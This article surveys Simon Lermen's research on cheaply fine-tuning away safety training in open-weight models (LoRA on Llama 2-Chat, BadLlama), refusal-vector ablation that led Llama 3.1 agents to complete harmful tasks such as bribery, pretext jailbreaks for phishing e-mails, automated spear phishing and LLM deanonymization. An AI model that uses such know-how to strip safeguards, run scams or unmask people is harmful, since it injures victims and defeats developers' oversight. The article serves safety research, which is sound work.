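# Simon Lermen's work on removing safety training from open-weight AI models

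## Who Simon Lermen is and what safety training does

Simon Lermen is an AI safety researcher who showed in October 2023 that anyone with a copy of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's freely downloadable language model, could remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed this training with one graphics processor (GPU) for less than $200. Their largest altered model refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests they tried.

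In the summer of 2023 Lermen joined the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, now called MATS, as a trainee. The program pairs people new to AI safety with established researchers in Berkeley, California. His mentor was Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. MATS lists Lermen as its fellow on the paper he wrote with Rogers-Smith and Ladish. All three authors appear under Palisade Research on the first version. Lermen worked there only briefly, as a contractor, and he signed the May 2024 revision "Unaffiliated", while his two co-authors kept the Palisade name.

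Since then, his affiliation has changed from project to project. In October 2024 he published a paper under Apart Research, a nonprofit that supports early-career safety researchers, and in February 2026 he published one under MATS, which he had rejoined in 2025. A journal article from the same month lists him as an independent researcher, and a June 2026 preprint lists his affiliation as "MATS Research".

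The LoRA paper had a companion in 2023, *BadLlama*, written with Pranav Gade. In October 2024, *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps by using tools such as e-mail or a browser. Lermen then worked with Fred Heiding of the Harvard Kennedy School on spear phishing, which is fraudulent e-mail written for one particular recipient. Their study first appeared in 2024, and the journal version is *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Lermen posted *Jailbreaking AI models to Phish Elderly Victims* in November 2025 and *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, on unmasking pseudonymous internet users, in February 2026. In July he was third author of a study of scam phone calls, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate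 Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026). By late November 2026 he had also posted a test of the hacking skills of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. A smaller part of his work, from 2023 to 2025, deals with models that deceive the automated tools meant to inspect them.

Since 2025 he has also written about where AI is heading, and he is a pessimist. Lermen (2025), in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, criticized superalignment, the plan to have AI systems align stronger ones. He argued that it needs too many things to go right: progress slow enough to leave time for it, AIs that become good at alignment research before they become good at making AI more powerful, a clear idea of what they should work on, and companies willing to spend the time that way. A commenter objected that some of these problems disappear if a company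 has a lead and is really trying. Lermen partly agreed, saying that he had aimed at what is realistically happening. In a November 2025 debate with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, *Will We Get Alignment by Default?*, he said that humanity may get only one attempt. His June 2026 post, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, discusses AI companies' plans to automate AI research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, some ten thousand times what 1,000 people could read. He also expects each advance to speed up the next, and capabilities to gain more than alignment, because good intentions are harder to score than a coding test. The reading estimate is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The growth argument is weaker, since it assumes that research overcomes shortages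 of data, hardware and time for experiments, as Lermen acknowledges. At the talk, a listener suggested that AI help might multiply the few alignment researchers more than the many capabilities researchers. Lermen thought this possible but unlikely, because the field cannot agree on what alignment means and companies earn more from capabilities.

### Open-weight and hosted models

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. The "70B" in Llama 2-Chat 70B means that it has roughly 70 billion of them. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. This is a hosted model, which CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism center at West Point, calls "closed". A developer can also publish the file, which lets anyone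 with suitable hardware download the model, run it and alter it. A model published this way, such as Llama 2-Chat, is called open-weight.

The choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights matters for safety because most of a hosted model's protection sits outside the weights. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can run a second program that checks the question and the answer and blocks either one. The developer can also keep logs, limit how much a user can ask, close an account, or repair a weakness the day after someone finds it. These controls don't come with downloaded weights. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, monitoring, classifiers and user limits depend on controlling access to the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the person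 running the model decides whether to switch it on. The developer can also attach a license that forbids misuse, but that is unlikely to deter a criminal. The download does include whatever training has written into the weights, so safety training is the main safeguard left for an open-weight model.

### How Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in two forms. Meta trained the base model to continue text, using about two trillion tokens, and nothing in that training taught it to decline a request. Llama 2-Chat was the same model after further training to hold a conversation, be useful and turn down harmful requests. Touvron and colleagues at Meta described the three steps of its safety training in *Llama 2* (2023).

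Meta first had annotators write prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, along with a safe answer to each. It then trained the model on these pairs until the model tended to give similar answers.

The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. Meta used many of these choices to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It built one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals conflict. For example, "I can't help with that" is safe but unhelpful. Llama 2-Chat then wrote answers, the reward models scored them, and training adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training used the safety score if the prompt came from the set of risky prompts or the answer's safety score was below a fixed threshold,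 and the helpfulness score otherwise.

The last step is called safety context distillation. Language models usually answer a risky prompt more carefully when it follows an instruction to be safe and responsible. Meta generated answers with such an instruction, then trained the model to give those answers without it. Since this could also make the model vague or overcautious, Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

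All of this depends on Meta being the last to train the model. Lermen and colleagues' main criticism of Meta's paper was that it describes the safety training and adversarial testing in detail but does not mention that someone with the weights could train the model in the opposite direction.

### Refusing and being unable

A model gets most of its knowledge of chemistry or computer security from the text used to train the base model. Safety training changes which reply the model gives to a request, so a model that refuses to write malicious software will generally still have the programming skill it had before. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, are good evidence for this. A few odd words at the end of a question cannot teach a model chemistry, so if it then answers competently, it must already have had the knowledge.

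Inability is much harder to undo than a trained refusal. If a model never learned a subject, no prompt can draw it out, and anyone who wants the model to have that ability must find the material and teach it, which may be a large job. A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering text about it out of the training data. Lermen and colleagues thought filtering might help somewhat, but not where the same knowledge has both good and bad uses, as with much of biology and nearly all of programming. They also knew of no technique that provably removes an unsafe ability from a finished model without damaging the rest of it.

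A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It doesn't measure how well the model can carry out those requests, so a model with a refusal rate of zero may answer every question and still get the hard ones wrong. A weak model with its refusals removed is still weak, and could be good enough to write a scam e-mail but useless for building a weapon. Removing refusals from a stronger model gives users access to greater capabilities.

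### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The computer repeatedly compares the model's reply to each example with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Companies use it for ordinary purposes, such as teaching a model their house style or the vocabulary of a medical specialty. Meta also used fine-tuning in its first safety step, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning can undo safety training. This can even happen by accident. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2023) in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

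Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than building a model. Touvron and colleagues reported that the initial training of the 70B model took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, which almost no one has access to. Adjusting all 70 billion weights is still demanding, because the computer has to hold several additional numbers in memory for each weight to calculate its next adjustment.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, avoids most of that burden. Much of what a language model does is multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get an output h, so that h = Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds a second term:

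h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and d columns, then A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The user chooses r, called the rank, to be far smaller than d. A reduces the d numbers of x to r numbers, and B expands those back to d. Training changes only A and B. B starts out filled with zeros, so the added term is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins.

Llama 2 70B contains matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67.1 million numbers each. With a rank of 16, for example, A and B each have 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers. That makes 262,144 numbers to train, about 0.4% of the original matrix. In exchange, the addition can change the output in only 16 independent directions out of 8,192. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a new task seldom takes more than a few directions, and their experiments supported this. Getting a model to comply with requests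 it would have declined also turned out to be possible with such a low-rank addition.

The frozen weights still have to be held in memory, but storing each one in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 halves the space they take. By Lermen and colleagues' figures, a 70-billion-weight model then needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-center GPU. Only one person has to do the training, because the finished A and B matrices make a small file that others can share and attach to the original model.

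## The 2023 experiments on Llama 2-Chat

In 2023, Lermen and his co-authors removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals in two ways and wrote a paper on each. For *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues altered the 13B model with ordinary fine-tuning, without LoRA or any similar shortcut. For the other paper, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA, which let them alter the 7B, 13B and 70B models on a single GPU. A May 2024 revision of that paper added Mixtral, a newer open-weight model from Mistral. Rogers-Smith and Ladish worked on both papers.

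Each paper gives a cost of less than $200. In the LoRA work, this covered renting the GPU and generating the training examples, but not people's time, although one engineer did most of the work.

Gade and colleagues compared the cost of undoing the safety training, at most $200, with the cost of Meta's initial training of the 13B model. Meta reported 368,640 GPU-hours for that training, which comes to $552,960 at $1.50 an hour, or roughly 2,800 times as much. The same arithmetic for the 70B model gives about $2.6 million, some 13,000 times the LoRA budget.

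These ratios compare the cost of building a model with the cost of altering one, so they show how many more people can afford to alter a model than to build one. They don't show how the cost of safety training compares with the cost of removing it, because they leave out Meta's spending on safety. Gade and colleagues say Meta hired more than 350 people for the first step of that training alone.

### AdvBench and RefusalBench

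Both papers measured refusals with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had published earlier in 2023 with their research on jailbreaks. Lermen and his co-authors considered it a poor test. Twenty-four of the instructions are slight variations on a request for help building a bomb, 19 mention insider trading and 17 mention government databases, so a model's score depends partly on how it handles a few repeated requests. The set also lacks requests about many large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons.

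So they made a second test, RefusalBench. They wrote some requests in each of seven categories of misuse and had GPT-4 generate about ten similar ones from each. This produced 783 requests: 143 for hateful content, 110 each for harassment, illegal activity, homicide and misinformation, and 100 each for hacking and for a miscellaneous group with many questions about weapons. Only seven mention a bomb. RefusalBench covers more ground than AdvBench, but it must also have some repetition, since its requests came from only about 80 originals. They share it only on request, which makes their results harder for outsiders to check.

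### Results for the 70B model

The altered 70B model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench requests (about 1%). On RefusalBench, it refused 5 of 783 requests (0.6%), with no more than two refusals in any category. The original model refused 744 (95%).

Lermen and colleagues later added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from their training examples. The altered model complied with most of these too, and its refusal rate over all 886 requests was 1.9%. This suggests the fine-tuning had weakened refusal beyond the topics it covered. The evidence is somewhat weak, because many of the copyright requests are fairly harmless.

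They also tested whether a jailbreak would have worked as well as altering the models. With a simple jailbreak, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of AdvBench requests, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused none with the same jailbreak.

Lermen and colleagues ran two standard tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, to check whether removing refusals had also damaged the models' abilities. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. The 70B model's MMLU score went from 0.62 to 0.63 and its HellaSwag score from 0.82 to 0.83. Mixtral's scores fell by less than 0.01 on each test. Changes this small are probably noise and give no sign of damage.

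The October 2023 post in which Lermen first announced the work gave lower RefusalBench counts than the revised paper. In the post, the altered 70B model refused 3 requests and the original refused 618 (79%). In the paper, the counts are 5 and 744. The rise from 3 to 5 may come from a change of method. For the revised paper, a human annotator read all of the altered model's answers, and Lermen and colleagues added the refusals that their automatic search had missed. They give no reason for the rise from 618 to 744, and they searched for the same phrases in both versions. The original model refused far more requests than the altered one on either count, but its exact refusal rate is uncertain.

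### Results for BadLlama

Gade and colleagues compared their 13B model with the original and also with WizardLM-uncensored, then the top-ranked "uncensored" 13B version of Llama 2 on a public leaderboard. Its developers had trained it to lack safety guardrails and had put the weights online. On AdvBench, each model had up to three attempts at every request. The refusal rates were:

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
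|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

Three contractors judged the RefusalBench answers in random order, without knowing which model had written them. They disagreed about what counted as a refusal in 3% of cases, and the authors settled those. Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60% to 80% of the requests, depending on the category. BadLlama followed 99.5% in most categories, but only 90% of the requests for hate speech. BadLlama did slightly worse than Llama 2-Chat on most of eight tests of general ability, but the scores were broadly similar.

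### What the tests measured

For AdvBench, both papers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This is easy, but it counts every other answer as compliance, including refusals in unusual words and answers that avoid the question. For example, if a model responds to a request for a scam e-mail with advice on spotting scams and uses none of the stock phrases, the answer counts as compliance even though it doesn't help the scammer.

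Gade and colleagues tried to catch deflections, their term for answers that politely dodge the question. One evaluator scored every RefusalBench answer 0 for completely unhelpful, 0.5 for moderately helpful or 1 for very helpful. Llama 2-Chat was completely unhelpful and WizardLM-uncensored was moderately helpful. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful, and it beat WizardLM-uncensored in every category. A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request, and placed BadLlama ahead of WizardLM-uncensored in every category except hate speech. These results are better evidence than phrase matching, and they make it unlikely that BadLlama was merely deflecting.

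A contractor can see that an answer is detailed and on the subject, but would need specialist knowledge to tell whether it is right, for example whether a piece of malicious code runs or a laboratory method works. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a later study from Palisade Research, points out that a model could score perfectly on compliance while producing gibberish. The MMLU and HellaSwag results show that the model kept its general knowledge, but not that it could help someone carry out an attack.

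From using the models, Lermen had the impression that the larger ones gave more relevant and better-reasoned answers. When he asked the smallest and largest altered models for a ten-step plan for a catastrophe, the smallest model's second step was to develop a plan. Later experiments on Llama models gave stronger evidence for this, using a measure that multiplied the share of harmful requests a model complied with by its score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Removing safeguards raised this measure more in larger models.

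### What the result added

The papers did little to change the harm people could do immediately, because in October 2023 anyone could already get a Llama 2 model that didn't refuse without using either method. Meta had published the base model, which never had any safety training, and other developers had tuned it on conversations that contained no refusals. Gade and colleagues list versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon without guardrails that anyone could download. Lermen cited such models as a reason to think that his own would add little risk if it leaked.

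The experiments on Llama 2-Chat were more informative about safety training than the existence of uncensored models was. The two papers are evidence that developers couldn't prevent uncensored models by publishing only the safety-trained version and keeping the base model private, because the safety-trained version is also cheap to alter. It may be the better starting point, since Meta has already trained it to be helpful. BadLlama's lead over WizardLM-uncensored is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the two models were also trained on different examples.

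A commenter on Lermen's post doubted that a fine-tuned model would help a criminal much more than an ordinary hosted chatbot, since someone who wants ransomware can ask a chatbot for the code under an innocent pretext. Lermen answered that he couldn't see how a pretext would work for a mass-shooting threat or for anthrax, and that smarter models would probably detect one. The commenter largely agreed about anthrax, but had seen a pretext that looked hard to block without making the model worse at legitimate work. Neither paper compared a fine-tuned model with a hosted chatbot given a pretext. The closest test was a comparison with a jailbreak, which was run on Llama 2-Chat itself.

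### Parallel work in 2023

Two other teams reported similar results at almost the same time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, needed only 100 examples and one GPU-hour. They altered eight models from five organizations and tested them on 200 harmful questions from categories left out of the training examples. Llama 2-Chat 7B went from answering none of the questions to answering 98.5%, and the 13B model from none to 99.5%. Although the examples were all in English, the altered 13B model was nearly as compliant in Chinese and French. Yang and colleagues left the largest Llama 2 model, the 70B, for future work because their hardware was limited. The LoRA paper altered that model using one GPU. Lermen said that the two teams had worked without knowing of each other.

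In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they measured the share of answers that got the top score. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised this rate from 0.3% to 80% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. Yang and colleagues got a higher figure with the same model and number of examples, perhaps partly because Qi's standard was stricter. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten harmful examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless data set raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat.

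These teams used different training examples, models and ways of judging answers, so the result is hard to attribute to a quirk in any one of them. People writing about AI policy now tend to cite the papers together. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, cites all four as evidence that safety training is cheap to reverse when the weights are available. It adds that safety training can also be reversed in hosted models, but that doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, with public weights. The claim about cost doesn't fit the 2023 figures, in which the hosted model was the cheapest to alter. The claim about irreversibility is right, because OpenAI, which Qi and colleagues told about the weakness before they published, could still tighten its checks, while Meta could not do so for copies of Llama 2 already downloaded.

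### What the authors withheld, and the dispute over publishing

Lermen and his co-authors did not publish the altered weights, the training examples or their exact methods. They also took precautions to keep the models from being stolen. Lermen reasoned that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to convince people. He acknowledged that the work might still inspire others to repeat it.

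Some readers thought even this was too much. One commenter had found the same weakness while fine-tuning models and had kept quiet because they had no solution. They thought it wrong to point out a safety problem without offering a fix, and strongly downvoted both Lermen's post and a companion post from the same MATS team for describing the mechanics at length. Another commenter had made the same discovery and was on a team that planned to take its results privately to politicians and ask for legislation. Lermen replied that he had asked a good number of people whether publishing would add danger. He thought someone had to show clearly that existing safety training doesn't survive LoRA before anyone could work on training that does.

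One reader asked for the RefusalBench requests, arguing that safety researchers needed a better test than AdvBench. Another thought the matter was overblown because, in their view, the models could only repeat what a search engine would find more easily.

Lermen seems to have had the stronger argument about publishing. LoRA was already a standard tool, and uncensored models were already online. Qi and colleagues had released their code and Yang and colleagues had described their method in full, so someone hoping to copy the work would have learned more from either group than from Lermen. The objection to publishing would be stronger if the technique were new or the model could do serious damage. It also isn't clear how anyone could have fixed weights that Meta had already released.

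### Does the finding hold for newer models?

In July 2024 Volkov, working without Lermen, removed the safety training from Meta's newer Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

In an evaluation from April 2026, researchers at Brown University, the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere examined Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was then among the strongest open-weight models. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found that its dual-use capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends, were similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of the testers then cut its refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core abilities. The 5% figure deserves some caution because it comes from *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written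 summary of the evaluation. If it is right, removing most refusals still cost only hundreds of dollars, for a model far more capable than Llama 2.

Broader tests have had similar results. *TamperBench* (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, and found that current defenses built into safety training mostly failed. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reported a pilot study of terrorist misuse in which open-weight models with their refusals removed had almost no guardrails left.

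Removing safety training also takes less skill than it did in 2023, when the computing was cheap but someone still had to know how to fine-tune a model. In May 2026, Michigan Public reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that removing guardrails had become dramatically easier and more popular within a few months.

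## Studies of misuse: agents, phishing and deanonymization

The 2023 experiments did not show how useful an altered model would be to a criminal. Lermen's later studies address that question more directly, but most of the models in them were hosted and unaltered, which matters when judging how much open weights add to the danger.

### Agents

In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale tested whether the refusals Meta had trained into Llama 3.1 still held when the model worked as an agent. They wrote 28 harmful tasks, including blackmail, stealing a password and talking someone out of voting. The agent had a search engine, a text browser, and a simulated mailbox, cryptocurrency wallet and file system. They also used 24 harmless tasks, such as checking facts or donating to a charity, to test whether the agent was competent. Together, the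 two sets of tasks make up the Safe Agent Benchmark.

The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 each refused all 28 harmful tasks when asked about them in an ordinary chat. When given tools, the unmodified 70B model completed 18 of the tasks, refused 7 and failed at the other 3. Editing its weights to suppress refusal raised the number completed to 26.

In one task, the agent had to e-mail a fictional senator, offer cryptocurrency for a vote against a bill regulating AI, and pay if the senator responded positively. The simulated mailbox always returned the same reply, which asked for the money first. The agent succeeded if it sent the right sum to the senator's wallet and then reported success. The wallet check is objective, but the agent could pass only by making a questionable decision, since the senator had only promised to consider the offer. Some other tasks had no such check, and the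 agent only had to report success.

The benchmark is also small, and several tasks are near-duplicates. The tasks range from hiring a killer to finding a sex shop that accepts cryptocurrency, which does little or no harm. Lermen and colleagues looked only at final answers, so they could have missed a refusal partway through. They gave the model the same permissive standing instruction in chat and as an agent, so the instruction alone can't explain the gap, but the results may not hold without it. The requests also differed, because the model had to give advice on a task in chat and carry it out as an agent. Even so, a few badly chosen tasks can't account for a drop from 28 refusals to 7.

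The paper is inconsistent about the 8B model. According to a chart caption, the model refused most of the harmful tasks and seemed to have had more effective safety training. The caption is probably wrong, since the main text and the appendix table both report that the model completed 18 tasks, and the table lists only 3 refusals.

Lermen and colleagues think Meta's safety training didn't cover the choices an agent faces. Other work from 2024 is consistent with this. In the first phishing study, described below, hosted models never refused to research a target. The study also cites two other papers, both from October 2024, that found weaker guardrails in agents. All of this evidence is about models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether current agents still have this weakness.

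Lermen and colleagues also proposed that developers test separately whether a model will carry out harmful tasks and whether it can, with refusals removed for the second test. Meta had measured the hacking risk of its Llama 3 models without trying to get around their refusals, which could make a model look safer than it is. Lermen and colleagues counted 771 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicated that someone had already removed the refusals.

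### Spear phishing

Lermen's first study with Fred Heiding tested whether AI could carry out spear phishing on real people without human help. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. For the AI groups, a tool using GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an e-mail based on the profile. Participants were split at random into four groups:

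| Group | E-mail | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Edited spam, the same for everyone | 12% |
| Human expert | Written by experts, the same for everyone | 54% |
| AI | Written for each person, with no human help | 54% |
| AI with human checks | Written for each person, corrected where needed | 56% |

The AI e-mails clearly got more clicks than the control, though the control was less enticing because it advertised a workshop that cost money. The tie with human experts is much less certain, because with 24 people in the expert group, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote a single e-mail for their whole group, so the study didn't test AI against a person who tailors each message. In 11 of the 24 expert e-mails, the link mistakenly extended through the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of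 the 13 who got the e-mail as intended. The mistake may have helped the experts, but the numbers are too small to tell.

The AI succeeded partly because it researched its targets well. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants had made this easier by giving their university and field when they signed up. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, taking about 34 minutes per target. The automated process cost about four cents per e-mail.

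Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Their model multiplies the average payoff from a victim ($136) by the share of people who click and the share of clicks that lead to a payoff, then subtracts costs. In the middle case of the 2026 journal version, 2.35% of clicks pay off, which brings in about $1.72 per e-mail, or $1.63 after costs. Building the tool would cost about $16,120, so a criminal would need 9,878 targets to break even. That number falls to 2,832 if 7.9% of clicks pay off and rises to 45,860 if 0.6% do. All three percentages come from legitimate online marketing, because nobody has a credible figure for phishing, so the profit estimates are largely guesswork.

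A reader of *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, the January 2025 post about the results, wondered why scammers weren't already fully using this strategy. The research team replied that it was only a matter of time.

The participants had consented to receive targeted marketing e-mails, but didn't know that these would be phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. The links led only to a survey. A university ethics board approved the deception, and participants got a full explanation afterwards. According to Heiding and colleagues, no participants complained.

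#### How much did open weights matter?

Every AI-written e-mail in this experiment came from a hosted model. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1, but they had too few participants to compare several models and judged Claude's e-mails the best. Most models refused when asked outright for a phishing e-mail, but would write the same message if the request didn't call it phishing. Heiding and colleagues thought this would be hard to prevent without blocking legitimate work, since a good phishing e-mail may differ from an ordinary one only in the sender's intentions. So in 2024 a phisher didn't need open weights or a model with its safety training removed.

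A larger study by another team shows that open-weight models can also personalize phishing e-mails effectively. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran an experiment on about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. They used only open-weight models on their own machines, reasoning that an attacker who wanted secrecy would avoid a hosted service. E-mails personalized by AI had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.9% for generic e-mails and 24.2% for e-mails personalized by hand. Personalizing an e-mail with AI cost about three cents.

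Here the AI did less than half as well as people. This doesn't directly contradict the first study, whose participants had signed up to receive e-mails and had supplied details about themselves. Czybik and colleagues started with only an e-mail address for each target, and they didn't try to find the best model or prompt. Still, 10% is probably a better estimate of the click rate in a mass campaign than 54%. In Heiding and colleagues' middle case, a click rate of 10% would raise the break-even point from 9,878 targets to about 69,000.

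#### Older targets

The second phishing study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), tested AI-written e-mails on older people, who lose large sums to online fraud. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists and recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer got one to three e-mails, and twelve people (11%) clicked a link.

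These people, whom the paper describes as "compromised", only clicked and then saw a page explaining the study. They had consented to a behavioral study on e-mails, which an ethics board had approved. Heiding and Lermen point out that volunteers who know they are in an e-mail study may be unusually careful, so the real rate could be higher. The bigger weakness is that the study had no control group, so it can't show whether AI-written e-mails fool older people more often than ordinary scams do.

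The clicks by model were 8 of 91 e-mails for Meta, 3 of 83 for Grok, 1 of 22 for Claude, 0 of 40 for DeepSeek and 0 of 33 for GPT. (These add up to 269 e-mails, although the paper gives a total of 268.) Meta and DeepSeek, which publish the weights of their models, had the highest and joint-lowest click rates, so there is no sign that open weights made a difference. The e-mails also used different templates, so it is hard to attribute the differences in click rates to the models.

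In a separate test, Heiding and Lermen sent each of six models 40 requests for scam messages. Two models were open-weight (Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek v3.1) and four were hosted (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). Some requests were blunt and others used common ways around refusals. GPT-5 and Claude complied least. The other four, two open-weight and two hosted, each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more kinds of request. The researchers reached all six models through programming interfaces and altered none of them, so the test compares how the developers trained their models and doesn't measure what someone could do with downloaded weights.

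#### Using AI to catch phishing

Models can also help defenders detect phishing. In the first study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing e-mails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate e-mails tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 15%, which would make a filter unusable. Claude also flagged all 51 of the AI-written e-mails sent to participants, while GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them.

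### Deanonymization

Many people post online under a pseudonym and let slip details about their job, city or hobbies. A skilled investigator can sometimes work out who they are, but the effort required has protected most people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models reduce that effort enough to identify thousands of people. The team included Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic.

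Researchers can only score such a test if they know who the subjects are, so the team mainly used people who had identified themselves. They found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. In one experiment, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 of these users. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

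The larger experiments matched profiles within a fixed pool. Models summarized what each person had revealed, picked out similar profiles and judged whether any was the same person. Lermen and colleagues reported two measures. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of people with a match in the pool whom it correctly identifies. A system that guesses only when it is very confident has higher precision and lower recall. At 99% precision, the results were:

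| Profiles matched | People sought | Pool | Recall | Recall of older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit's main film forum to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Older Reddit comments to newer ones | about 5,000 | about 10,000 | about a third | near 0% |

In the two Reddit experiments, the researchers split each person's posts into two profiles, so they knew the true match. The split by date left a one-year gap so that the system couldn't rely on people discussing the same news in both profiles. People who revealed more were much easier to find. In the film experiment, at 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

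The exact LinkedIn figure is uncertain because another passage in the paper gives 33.0% for the same pool size and precision. Both figures are far above 0.1%.

The older method is adapted from one that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data such as ratings, and does badly when two profiles have little in common. The film profiles shared only 2.5 titles on average, so the method was a weak baseline. The team didn't compare its system with methods that identify people by writing style. The results are good evidence that language models can use messy text that the Netflix method can't, but they don't show that every older technique would have failed.

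#### Would it work on people who are really hiding?

Recall would probably be lower for an average profile. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying hard to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that precision should fall less, because a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more wrong guesses about an average profile.

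But precision also depends on how many of the people sought are in the pool at all. In the main experiments everyone was, while a real searcher may be looking for people who have no second account. The paper gives a formula for this, here with shorter symbols:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people being searched for who have a match in the pool, and R is recall. M is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong profile. F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any profile. When π is low enough, even a small F produces more false matches than true ones.

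Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system would still have about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To achieve that, the system would have to produce false matches for fewer than about one in a million people without a match. They tested only 5,000 such people, so the estimate must come from a setting where they saw no false matches. Zero in 5,000 is also compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,700, which would put precision under 2%. The evidence that the system works when matches are this rare is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the main results.

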